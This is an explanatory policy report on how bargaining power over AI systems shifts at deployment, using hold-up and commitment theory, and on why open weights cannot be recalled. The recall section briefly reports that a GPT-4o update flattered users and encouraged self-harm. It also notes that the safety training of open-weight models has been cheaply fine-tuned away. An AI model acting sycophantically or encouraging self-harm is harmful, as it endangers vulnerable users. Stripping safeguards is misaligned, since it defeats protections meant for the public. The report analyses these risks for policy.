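# How developers and governments lose bargaining power over an AI system once it is deployed

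## Who bargains over the terms of an AI system, and what can each side withhold?

The terms of an AI system are the conditions under which a developer supplies it and others may use it. Developers of large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, settle these terms with governments, businesses and the public. What each party gets depends a good deal on its leverage, which is its ability to get better terms by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side wants. A developer can withhold its model, and a government can withhold approval, money or access to its data.

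Some of this leverage goes away at deployment, when people outside the development team start using the model. How much goes away depends on who then holds a copy of the model, who can see how people use it, and who can change it or turn it off.

### What a developer hands over

The most important part of a trained model for bargaining is its weights, a very long list of numbers. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, describes them as values learned from many examples during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored on disk as a file. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of the weights of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, at about 1.3 terabytes, which is small enough for a portable hard drive.

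A developer can physically deliver a model's weights to a government. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, with armed security and the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, describes the delivery, and *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* (van der Weij) reproduces the passage. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network.

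Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it, given enough computers. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, takes at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 in total, excluding servers. That is a serious obstacle for a university group but a small one for a ministry. Having the weights also avoids the expense of training a leading model from scratch, which is hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

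### Hosted, customer-run and open-weight models

Most people use hosted models. The weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and users send requests over a network. As Solaiman and colleagues point out, the host can monitor this traffic, limit its rate and block a user at any time. It can also change the model without notice, which helps a developer that has found a flaw but may cause problems for a customer that has built a product on the old version.

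The host is sometimes a different company from the developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, runs models from several developers through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. Access to this information then becomes something to bargain over. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic and to allow 30 days' retention and possible human review. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that customers had chosen the service to keep their data away from developers. AWS's later rules, in *Data retention*, still make human review a condition of access, but AWS carries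 it out and shares nothing with the developer.

When a customer runs a model on systems it owns or contracts for, the developer may have no access to the model. The fullest public description of such a deployment comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic brought against the US Department of War (the Department of Defense) after the department barred the company from military work in early 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's part in the deployment ends once it provides the model to the department or to a prime contractor. It cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool inside the government version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic does not receive the scores. Anthropic also cannot patch a deployed model the way a software company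 patches a program. It has to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the department test before approving it for operational use.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), so the district court's legal conclusions were not final. The district court's account of who can access the model rests on facts that neither side contested in that case.

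Customer-run deployment can be a commercial product. Sambi (2026), a vice president at Google, announced in April 2026 that the company's Gemini models could run in a customer's own data centre. One version runs on hardware supplied by Google and has no connection to outside networks.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone may download them. Users can retrain the model on their own data, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody else can watch. The developer may attach a licence with conditions, though NTIA notes that such licences can be hard to enforce. Websites that distribute models can take the weights down, but people keep the copies they have already made. "Open-weight" is a narrower label than "open source", because developers who publish weights often withhold the training code and data. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access,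 from no outside access to publication of everything needed to rebuild the model, but where the weights are held matters more for bargaining than these finer distinctions.

| Deployment | Who holds a copy | Who can see use | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Hosted by a cloud partner | Developer and partner | Partner; the developer only if the terms allow it | Partner, with versions from the developer | Partner |
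| Customer-run | Developer and customer (or its contractor) | Customer | Customer, by installing a new version from the developer | Customer |
| Open-weight | Anyone who downloads it | Each user, for that user's own copy | Anyone with a copy | Each user, for that user's own copy |

The table shows technical ability. A contract can add to it. For example, a cloud partner might promise to cut off a customer whenever the developer asks, but the developer then relies on the partner to keep that promise.

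### The parties and what they can withhold

Four parties have a stake in the terms: the developer, the government as regulator, the government as customer, and the system's other users. Cloud companies and prime contractors often act as intermediaries between them and can withhold their own computing power.

Before release, the developer's strongest source of bargaining power is its ability to withhold the model itself. It can also withhold later versions, engineers to install and adapt the system, and what it knows about how the model fails. Withholding these gives the developer little power if the customer can buy from another vendor. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told Anthropic that his department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised the company's concerns.

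As a regulator, a government can withhold permission, which is often something more routine than a licence to sell AI. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received the Top Secret clearance that allowed it to support classified projects. Its models also needed security authorisation for use with sensitive government data on cloud systems. Without these approvals, buyers in the same government who wanted the product could not have used it for that work.

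As a customer, a government can withhold money. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Department of War was worth up to $200 million over two years. A government can also withhold facilities, expertise and intelligence that developers can't easily buy. Los Alamos provided a supercomputer and a classified network to run o3 on. OpenAI's *US Department of Energy collaboration* describes how scientists at the national laboratories test models on specialist problems and give the developer structured feedback. Governments also hold classified intelligence about who might try to steal a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers may need this intelligence to protect themselves but don't have access to it. An agency can decline to provide any of this help without a new law.

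A government can be both a developer's regulator and its customer, and officials can use their regulatory power to get the terms they want as a customer. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and prevent other agencies and the department's partners from working with it. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply the model without its restrictions. Such an order would take something from the developer rather than withhold something from it, but the threat still affects the bargain because a developer that expects to be compelled gains less by refusing.

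Other users, from large banks to people with a chatbot subscription, can withhold their payments and their data. Most are too small to negotiate and can only accept the terms or go without the system. On Bedrock, for example, an organisation can set a policy that forbids human review of its prompts, but it then loses access to Claude Fable 5. Some business customers have more room to negotiate, because AWS and the developer consider requests for exemption account by account.

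### What the terms cover

Permitted uses attract the most attention, but the parties also have to agree on who may inspect and test the model, who decides on updates, who protects the weights and the data, what the customer pays, and how either side can withdraw.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, has been drafting a contract clause for AI systems. The first version of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. In *GSA's New AI Clause*, the law firm Baker Botts read this as overriding vendors' safety policies. According to JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*, the contractor would also have had to give notice of certain changes to the system, and the government could have suspended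 use over performance problems. A contractor that lost its contract for breaching the draft's "Unbiased AI Principles" would have owed reasonable decommissioning costs.

By June 2026 GSA had made some concessions. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a revised proposal that pulls back from the broad licence, caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning, and requires the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause.

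The effect of the word "irrevocable" would have depended on who ran the model. A developer that hosts the model could still turn it off, but would breach the contract by doing so. If the customer runs the model, the developer cannot turn it off, regardless of the licence terms.

Some terms create oversight rights, which are enforceable powers to inspect, test, be told about, restrict or stop a system. The Department of War's testing of each new Claude model is an example, if the department can insist on the test. A price is not an oversight right, and neither is a ban on some use unless somebody can police it. Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called this policy "a purely contractual limit": the company could not enforce it by technical means and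 had no direct view of how the department used the model.

### One contract under three kinds of deployment

Suppose a developer is about to supply a ministry with a model to sort case files and draft letters. The contract bars the ministry from using the model to monitor citizens, allows it to test every new version, and allows either side to leave after giving notice. Until they sign, either side can refuse the deal. The developer would then lose a sale, and the ministry would have to buy another model or carry on without one.

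If the developer hosts the model, it keeps a good deal of control after signing the contract. OpenAI's February 2026 deal with the Department of War is a real example. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the model runs only in the cloud, behind filters and checks that OpenAI operates and can update, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. In the imagined case, a developer with this set-up has some chance of noticing that the ministry has begun to monitor citizens, and it can stop the service. The risk for the ministry is that the developer may change or stop a system its staff use every day.

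If the ministry starts running the model on its own machines, the developer loses any direct way to see a breach of the contract, even if the contract's wording stays the same. The developer might learn of a breach from a whistleblower or a newspaper, and it could then go to court or refuse to supply the next version. Refusing the next version is a real threat if newer models are much better, but a weak one if the ministry is content with the model it has. The ministry controls the logs and can shut the model down, and no outsider can cut off its access.

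A government may still find the model hard to give up. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," one of Keating's interviewees said of the system at Los Alamos. When the Pentagon began removing Claude, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that technicians could swap one model for another in minutes, but retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. A supplier that knows this can ask for more at renewal, a version of what economists call the hold-up problem.

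If the developer publishes the weights, the ministry can download them without signing anything. The ban on monitoring citizens then binds the ministry only if the licence includes it and a court will enforce it. The developer can still sell support, or keep its next model private. But neither the ministry nor anyone else now needs the developer's consent to use this model, which is awkward for the government as a regulator. A regulator that wanted the model tested before release can still test it, but cannot recall the copies already downloaded if the results are bad.

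The developer can no longer threaten to withhold the model once its weights are public. When the ministry runs its own copy, the power to shut it off passes to the ministry. In all three cases, the developer can still refuse to supply the next version, and the ministry can still stop paying for whatever it still buys. The question is which other powers disappear, pass to the other side or survive at deployment, and what it takes to keep one that would otherwise be lost.

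## Why does bargaining power change at deployment?

What a party can get from a negotiation depends on what it would have if the talks failed, which economists call its disagreement point. A developer that needs a government's permission to release a model earns nothing from that model if the talks fail. Once the model is permanently released, the developer earns its money whether or not it agrees to any oversight, so it has much less to lose by refusing.

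Most of the theory behind this shift comes from studies of car factories, copper mines and the causes of war. It closely describes a customer's dependence on a model, but it needs more care when applied to a developer or government that has given away what it was threatening to withhold.

### Investments that tie one side to the other

The hold-up problem arises when one side makes an investment that is worth less outside the relationship, and the other side then reopens the terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher that has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day. Moving the press elsewhere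 would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day after running costs.

Once the press is in place, the first publisher can refuse to pay more than $3,600 a day. The owner then loses money on the investment but still does better by accepting than by turning to anyone else. The publisher has taken $1,900 a day from the owner and could have taken almost $2,000. Klein and colleagues call that $2,000 an appropriable quasi-rent, meaning income the owner was counting on to justify the investment but that the partner can take once the owner has spent the money. Without the second publisher, $3,000 a day would be at risk.

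The press owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper has to be printed on time, so the owner can claim a breakdown and push for a higher price, and the publisher would struggle to prove in court that the claim was false. According to Klein and colleagues, newspapers generally owned their presses, while book publishers generally did not. Printing a book can be delayed, and a printer anywhere in the country can do it.

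Competition at the start does not prevent a later loss of bargaining power. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, describes how a contest among many bidders becomes a relationship between a few parties once one of them has made a specialised investment, and how that relationship continues when the contract is renewed. The investment need not be planned, since some of it builds up as employees learn by doing.

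A customer that has rebuilt its work around one model is in the press owner's position. Suppose a ministry pays $5 million a year for a model, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price, but moving the ministry's procedures, databases and staff to it would cost $2 million. At renewal, the developer can ask for almost $2 million extra, and staying will still cost the ministry less than switching. Developers can be in the same position. Anthropic's 18 months of security vetting, for example, are worth little outside the US government.

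*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a related case. Users and suppliers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, spend effort fitting their workflows to an online platform. The platform can then block automated access or demand a share of the gains for allowing it. Users and suppliers who expect this invest less. An unconditional right to use agents would fix that but leave agent suppliers with too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people. Zhang and Xu consider a compromise in which the platform must admit agents that meet a safety standard and may refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate the argument and do not estimate the size of the problem on any real platform.

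A customer is more exposed when switching suppliers is harder, and it has some control over how hard switching will be. Williamson points out that a buyer can avoid depending on one supplier by accepting a less specialised product that performs somewhat worse. A ministry could likewise give up some features of its preferred model so that its procedures also work with other models.

### What the contract leaves out

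One apparent protection is a long contract with a fixed price. Klein and colleagues describe one from 1919, in which General Motors agreed to buy almost all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years so that Fisher could safely invest in specialised stamping machines. This commitment exposed General Motors to overcharging, so the contract fixed the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, limited it to what Fisher charged other carmakers, and sent price disputes to arbitration.

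Demand for closed cars then grew quickly. General Motors came to believe the price was far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own. In 1926 General Motors took over the company completely. The economist Ronald Coase and others later disputed this history, and Klein defended it in 2000, so the case is better as an illustration of hold-up than as proof.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract can list everything. They distinguish the specific rights a contract lists from residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the asset's owner. If a contract between a publisher and a printer doesn't mention a second print run, the printer, which owns the press, decides whether there will be one. Both sides may want the second run, but the printer can charge more for it because it can refuse.

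Contracts for AI have many gaps, because nobody can list in advance every use, update or inspection that might matter. Grossman and Hart treat ownership and control as nearly the same thing, but with AI, whoever runs the model benefits from the gaps, even if someone else owns it. In a dispute over something the contract doesn't mention, that party can carry on as it likes until a court orders it to stop.

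Courts can't fill every gap in a contract, even when both parties know what happened. Oliver Hart and John Moore modelled this problem in 1988, and Kultti (2005) summarises their model in the lecture notes *FDPE IO-Theory Part 2*. In the model, a buyer and a seller have to deal with each other. Each can see what the other has invested but can't prove it to an outsider, so a contract can't reward the investment directly and the two end up renegotiating. For instance, a developer might know that a ministry has put real effort into learning to test the developer's models, but that effort is hard to prove in court.

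### Mines, car plants and the obsolescing bargain

In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift in bargaining power between multinational companies and governments. A mining company choosing among several countries can demand good terms. Once it has dug a mine, it can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or seize the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews the evidence, including the cases of two American copper companies that Chile nationalised. Anaconda got no compensation, while Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, recovered nearly all the value of its investment.

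In Vernon's account, power moves towards the government because the mine stays within its reach. The same account fits a developer that builds a data centre abroad on the promise of low taxes. Releasing a model tends to move power towards the developer, and Mexico's car industry is a closer precedent for this. Eden and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Bennett and Sharpe, who found that the Mexican government was strongest when foreign carmakers were still asking to enter its market. The companies gained power once they had formed strong relationships with local suppliers and buyers.

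Vernon's prediction did poorly in manufacturing generally, and worst in high technology. Eden and colleagues explain that high-technology companies have smaller, more mobile investments and know-how that is hard to copy. A company that keeps bringing in new technology also gives the government a reason to treat it well. Developers that expect to have a better model next year are in much the same position. The record therefore doesn't support a general rule that governments either lose or gain power after letting a company in. The change in power depends on which side can still leave and which side still needs something from the other.

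### Promises that are hard to believe

A government could allow a release now in return for the developer's promise to accept oversight later. But this deal faces a commitment problem: the government may not believe the promise, because the developer will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

Political scientists developed this idea to explain wars. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that two rational states can almost always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, so a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach one. One answer is that a state whose power is growing can't commit to keeping today's terms once it is stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that to avoid war, the side that is weak now must promise the strong side at least as much as the strong side could get by fighting now. If power then shifts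 far enough and fast enough, the once-weak side is certain to want to break that promise. The strong side foresees this, so it fights before the shift happens.

The government's bargaining power before a release is temporary. If it doesn't trust the developer's promise to accept oversight, it may block the release, even though both sides would have preferred a release with oversight to no release. The developer is then worse off because it couldn't make a believable promise.

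Powell warned that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label that explains nothing if the cases share only the fact that nobody can bind themselves. The comparison between developers and states is limited because a developer is usually subject to a court, while states have no court above them. A promise of future inspections is hard to believe only to the extent that the courts are slow, the wording is vague, or the developer can move out of reach.

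### When one side hands over its leverage

Hold-up requires an investment, but a developer or government can also lose bargaining power without one, by giving up something it controlled. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer withhold them, even if no user has spent any money on adapting to the model. A government that grants a permanent permission can no longer threaten to refuse it, whether or not anyone depends on the system.

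A better parallel is the economist Kenneth Arrow's puzzle about selling information. Buyers want to see the information before they pay for it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an American agent in Moscow who wants to sell the KGB a list of spies' names. The KGB won't buy the list without checking it, and won't pay once it knows the names. The paper shows that the sale could go ahead if the buyer had a believable way to forget the information whenever it chose not to buy, and suggests that software running inside secure hardware could do this.

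They describe the puzzle as closely related to hold-up, but the two call for different remedies. A ministry held up by its supplier can reduce the cost of switching to another. A developer that has published its weights would need everyone to delete their copies to regain its bargaining power. Before publishing, a developer can avoid the problem by letting buyers test a hosted model without giving them the weights.

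A party can keep some leverage after handing something over. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), which is about humans bargaining with very capable AI, distinguishes two sources of leverage. One side has leverage if the other depends on what it supplies, or if it can make the other worse off when talks fail. A government that has permanently granted permission for a model no longer supplies anything the developer needs for that model. It may still be able to make the developer worse off, for example by cancelling contracts for other products.

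### One oversight right at three prices

An example with invented numbers shows how much timing can matter. Suppose permission to release a model is worth 100 to its developer, while release leaves the government 10 worse off because it has to deal with added risks. An oversight right, such as the power to inspect the model and order changes, would be worth 50 to the government and leave the developer 20 worse off. If the developer releases the model with this right attached, the developer gains 80 and the government gains 40, for a total of 120 before either pays the other anything.

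The two sides divide the gain from agreement equally if they have equal bargaining power and can pay each other in money. This follows from John Nash's standard theory of bargaining, in which the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal.

Before release, the developer and the government both get nothing if the talks fail. They share the 120 and get 60 each, so the developer grants the right and pays the government 20.

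After an irrevocable release, the developer gets 100 and the government loses 10 if they make no deal. Adding the right would still raise their combined total from 90 to 120. If they split the extra 30 equally, the developer ends up with 115 and the government with 5, which requires the government to pay the developer 35.

Now suppose the government can still suspend the model after release, but the public would lose *d* from the lost service. If the talks fail and the government suspends the model, the developer gets 0 and the government loses *d*. If the government leaves the model running, it loses 10. The developer will therefore believe a threat to suspend only if *d* is below 10. When *d* is 5, the developer grants the right and pays 17.5, almost as much as before release.

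| Situation | If talks fail (developer, government) | After a deal (developer, government) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0, 0 | 60, 60 | Developer pays 20 |
| After irrevocable release | 100, −10 | 115, 5 | Government pays 35 |
| After release, suspension costs the public 5 | 0, −5 | 62.5, 57.5 | Developer pays 17.5 |

While the threat is credible, the developer pays 20 minus half of *d*, so the payment falls gradually to 15 as *d* approaches 10. Just above 10, the developer stops believing the threat and the government has to pay 35 instead. A small rise in the public's dependence on the model can therefore move the price by 50. Hold-up matters here because *d* rises as hospitals, banks and ministries build their work around the system.

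The equal split is only an assumption. A government that negotiates poorly and gets just a fifth of any gain ends up with 24 if it bargains before release and −4 if it bargains after an irrevocable release. Release lowers its payoff by 28, compared with 55 under the equal split, because it had less to lose. But the deal it signs after release leaves it worse off than if nobody had built the model. Mohseni stresses that bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which may be lower than what it had before the two sides met.

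### Three ways an oversight right can fail

**The right costs more.** After irrevocable release, the right is still worth having and the developer is still willing to sell it, but the government pays 35 instead of receiving 20. A regulator with no budget for buying concessions may go without the right. A regulator that can pay may also go without it if new talks would cost more than the 30 that the two sides stand to gain. Before release, they had to negotiate over permission anyway, so adding the right to those talks might have cost very little.

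**The threat stops being credible.** A government may keep the legal power to suspend a model but gain no bargaining power from it, because everyone knows that a suspension would hurt the public too much. In the example, the price of the right is then the same as after irrevocable release. Unlike after irrevocable release, however, the government can make the threat credible again by arranging a backup that lowers *d* from 12 to 5.

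A government's right to order changes to a model loses value once other people have copies. If thousands of people already have their own, the developer can change only its own copy. If the right is now worth 5 to the government but granting it would still cost the developer 20, no price suits both. Even with unlimited money and legal authority, the government could not buy the control it could have had before release.

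These failures can overlap, but one power can also weaken while another remains useful. A government's threat against a developer that hosts its own model may no longer be credible, while an inspection right would be just as useful as before. Once a model's weights are published, a right to withdraw the model loses its value, but a right to see the developer's safety tests might keep most of its value.

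### Does timing matter if the parties can always bargain later?

The developer grants the right in every row of the table, and only the payment changes. Economists associate this result with Coase's 1960 article on social cost. If bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the efficient outcome no matter who holds the rights at the start. On this view, deployment changes who pays for oversight but not whether the public gets it.

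Williamson replies that Coase never believed bargaining was free. Coase assumed it was in the first 15 pages of his article, which some economists took as a description of real contracts, but he argued in the remaining 29 that the assumption was wrong and misleading. Real negotiations take time and lawyers, and they can fail.

Grossman and Hart have a stronger reply, because they accept for the sake of argument that later bargaining is free. Even then, how the parties expect to divide the gains affects what they do beforehand. Suppose the developer could spend 8 on logging tools that cut its cost of providing the oversight right from 20 to 10, a saving that makes the tools worth building. If the parties are going to settle the price after release, the lower cost will bring the price down from 35 to 30. The developer will then keep only 5 of the saving, which is less than the tools cost, so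 it won't build them. If they fix the price before the developer decides, it keeps the full 10 and builds the tools.

Who pays also matters. An economist may be indifferent to a difference of 55 between two rows of a table because it is a transfer, but a government that has to pay it probably won't be.

### Remedies in theory

The simplest remedy is to agree on the right to inspect before release. In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that being unable to describe future events in advance need not matter if the parties can foresee what the possible outcomes would be worth to them. Earlier theorists had argued that this inability makes contracts incomplete. Under Maskin and Tirole's approach, the parties agree on a procedure in which each later reports what has happened, with payments designed to make honest reporting in each party's interest. A developer and a ministry could therefore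 agree on a way to establish what an inspection of next year's model is worth without having to describe the model.

Hart and Moore replied in the same year that the parties may be unable to rule out renegotiation. When the penalties that keep the reports honest would hurt both sides, both would rather renegotiate than apply them. According to Kultti's notes, this matters because parties that could rule out renegotiation would lose nothing by doing so, since they could write the result they expected from it into the original contract. The procedure also requires each side to know what the right is worth to the other, but a ministry may have little idea what an inspection costs a developer.

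Sometimes the government can take more money in advance. If it expects to pay 35 for the right after release, it can ask for 55 instead of 20 before giving permission, and both sides will still end up with 60. But a developer whose income starts at release may not have 55 to pay. An advance payment also doesn't help if there will be nothing to use the right on by the time the government buys it.

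An option to claim a right later is useful when nobody knows yet whether the government will need that right. Suppose the right is equally likely to be worth 50 or 10 to the government, and always costs the developer 20 to provide. Granting it outright produces an average gain of 10. If the government can instead claim it later for a fixed price of 20, it will do so only when the right is worth 50, and the average gain rises to 15. The fixed price also protects the government from having to pay 35, the price if the two sides bargained later and split the gain equally. Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt showed in 1995 that option contracts can solve the hold-up problem in Hart and Moore's earlier model, provided a court can tell whether the seller delivered. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design With Unverifiable Information*, took a related approach in which the original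 contract sets the rules for renegotiation.

The developer could also hand over something valuable that it loses if it breaks its word. Economists call this a hostage, or a bond if it is money. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) contrasts such arrangements, which support a relationship, with threats that one side makes to get ahead of the other. In a later lecture, Williamson quotes an early example, a Mesopotamian treaty from around 1750 BC in which the parties called down curses on themselves if they failed to send troops.

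The example shows how large a bond would have to be. Suppose the developer pays its 20 at signing and promises to grant the right after release. It ends up 20 behind if it keeps the promise, and 15 ahead if it instead sells the right to the government for 35. Breaking the promise therefore gains it 35, so the bond has to be larger than 35. The government might also invent a breach to keep the money, which is a reason to let a neutral third party hold it.

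Reputation can secure a promise as a bond would, without anyone having to post one. Klein and colleagues argue that a company will behave if its future profits from the relationship are worth more than the gain from cheating once. If each later approval is worth 10 to the developer, it needs to expect at least four of them to outweigh a gain of 35, and more if they are far off. This fails if both sides know which deal will be the last. The developer would cheat on that one, so the government won't trust it on the one before, and so on back to the start. Klein and colleagues note that a company with a valuable brand has something to lose even in its last deal with a particular customer. For that reason, a developer that sells to many governments might keep its promise to one of them.

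Joint ownership goes furthest, because it puts both sides' assets under one owner. General Motors ended its dispute with Fisher this way. Buying 60 per cent of Fisher in 1919 had not been enough because, according to Klein and colleagues, the Fisher brothers kept complete control of the company. But in Grossman and Hart's theory, managers who lose control of their assets have less reason to invest effort in them, and the new owner can't commit to interfering only when that would help. A government that took over a developer would no longer have to bargain for inspections, but it would be inspecting its own AI systems.

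## Why can weights not be recalled once copies are out?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. That August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, and by early 2026 people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have reversed this release. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, the company could have published a corrected version, but the copies on other people's computers would not have changed.

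Weights can't be recalled the way a faulty car can, because a developer that asks for them back can get, at most, a promise that nobody has kept a copy.

### From one file to a family of models

Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it offline and can also rehost it, meaning upload it to another website. Once the model is rehosted, removing the original page doesn't stop new people from getting it.

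People who have a copy of the weights can also change it. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. They can also quantise the model, which stores each weight less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or merge two models that descend from the same original. In the simplest kind of merge, each number in the new file is the average of the numbers at the same position in the two parent files. If a number is 0.4 in one parent and 0.8 in the other, it is 0.6 in an equal merge. The original model's contribution remains in a file with a different name and different numbers, and nobody can remove it.

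Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, observe that none of this needs the developer's help or knowledge. Public repositories hold millions of models, many adapted from a fairly small number of original releases. Some adaptations remove safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues found thousands of text models online that people had fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

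People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes undermines its safety training, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A safety test that a government negotiated before release therefore covers only the version the developer published. A recall would have to reach every adapted version too, including those whose makers never said which model they started from.

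### The controls that stop at the download

Toh and Jain list what a developer can do while it hosts a model, none of which it can do to a copy that someone has downloaded. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, likewise says that a developer keeps some operational control under every form of access short of downloadable weights.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
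|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can log requests and investigate abuse | Only the holder knows what the copy does |
| Rate limits | The developer caps each user's requests | The holder's computing power is the only cap |
| Revocation | The developer closes the user's account | The licence may end, but the file still works |
| Forced updates | The developer replaces the model for everyone | The holder decides whether to install a new version |
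| Shutdown | The developer ends the service | Each holder decides when to stop |

A developer that publishes weights and also sells hosted access to the same model keeps all five controls over its own service. They are less effective, though, because a user who loses an account can still use the model by taking on the trouble and expense of running a downloaded copy elsewhere.

Some open-weight developers acknowledge that they can't recall weights after release. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its models. They call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. They also warn that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to products built on it, and that a fix reaches only the products whose makers install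 it. Z.AI has little reason to exaggerate the problem, since it has a commercial interest in open weights.

### What hosting sites and cloud companies can do

On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2, a group of language models that anyone could download. The team took them down about a day later, saying it had missed a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. By then other people had copies, which they uploaded to Hugging Face under their own accounts, and commercial services began running the largest model for paying customers. The licence allowed all of this. Even if the models had then failed the test badly, Microsoft could not have stopped people from getting them.

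In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face page without giving a public reason. Software that downloaded the model from that page stopped working until someone pointed it to another address. This was easy to fix because other users had already uploaded copies.

Nobody knows how many copies of either model still exist. Download counts are a poor guide because one user may download the same file many times, and copies passed on by hard drive aren't counted.

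Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from a hosting site is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may give up if the model isn't on the main sites. Removal does much less to stop determined people, who can look for a rehosted copy or ask someone who saved one. Hosting sites can also remove adapted versions, such as those modified for harmful purposes, and leave the original up. But a site has to be willing to act, and one in another country may have different rules.

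Many users can't afford the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so they have to rent it from cloud companies, which can refuse them. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise that the groups able to misuse them are mostly well-resourced.

To use this power well, the cloud company has to know who its customers are and what they are running. Criminals can hide who they are by breaking into other people's accounts. Researchers at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant found that fraudulent use of AI services can cost up to $100,000 in a single day, according to a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). Checking what customers are running is hard to reconcile with the privacy that cloud companies promise them.

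A group can also buy its own hardware to run a published model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a cluster of only a few can run it. A government that wants to control a published model through computing power therefore has to monitor much smaller chip buyers than one that only wants to control training.

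### What a licence can require

Some open-weight licences impose few conditions. Microsoft released the largest WizardLM-2 model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the weights if they keep certain notices. The licence's copyright permission is expressly "irrevocable", so Microsoft had no right to withdraw it from anyone who followed the terms.

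Meta's Llama licences require companies with over 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and they prohibit certain uses for everyone. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end their licence, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Bengio and colleagues cite these restrictions as one reason Llama models don't usually count as open source.

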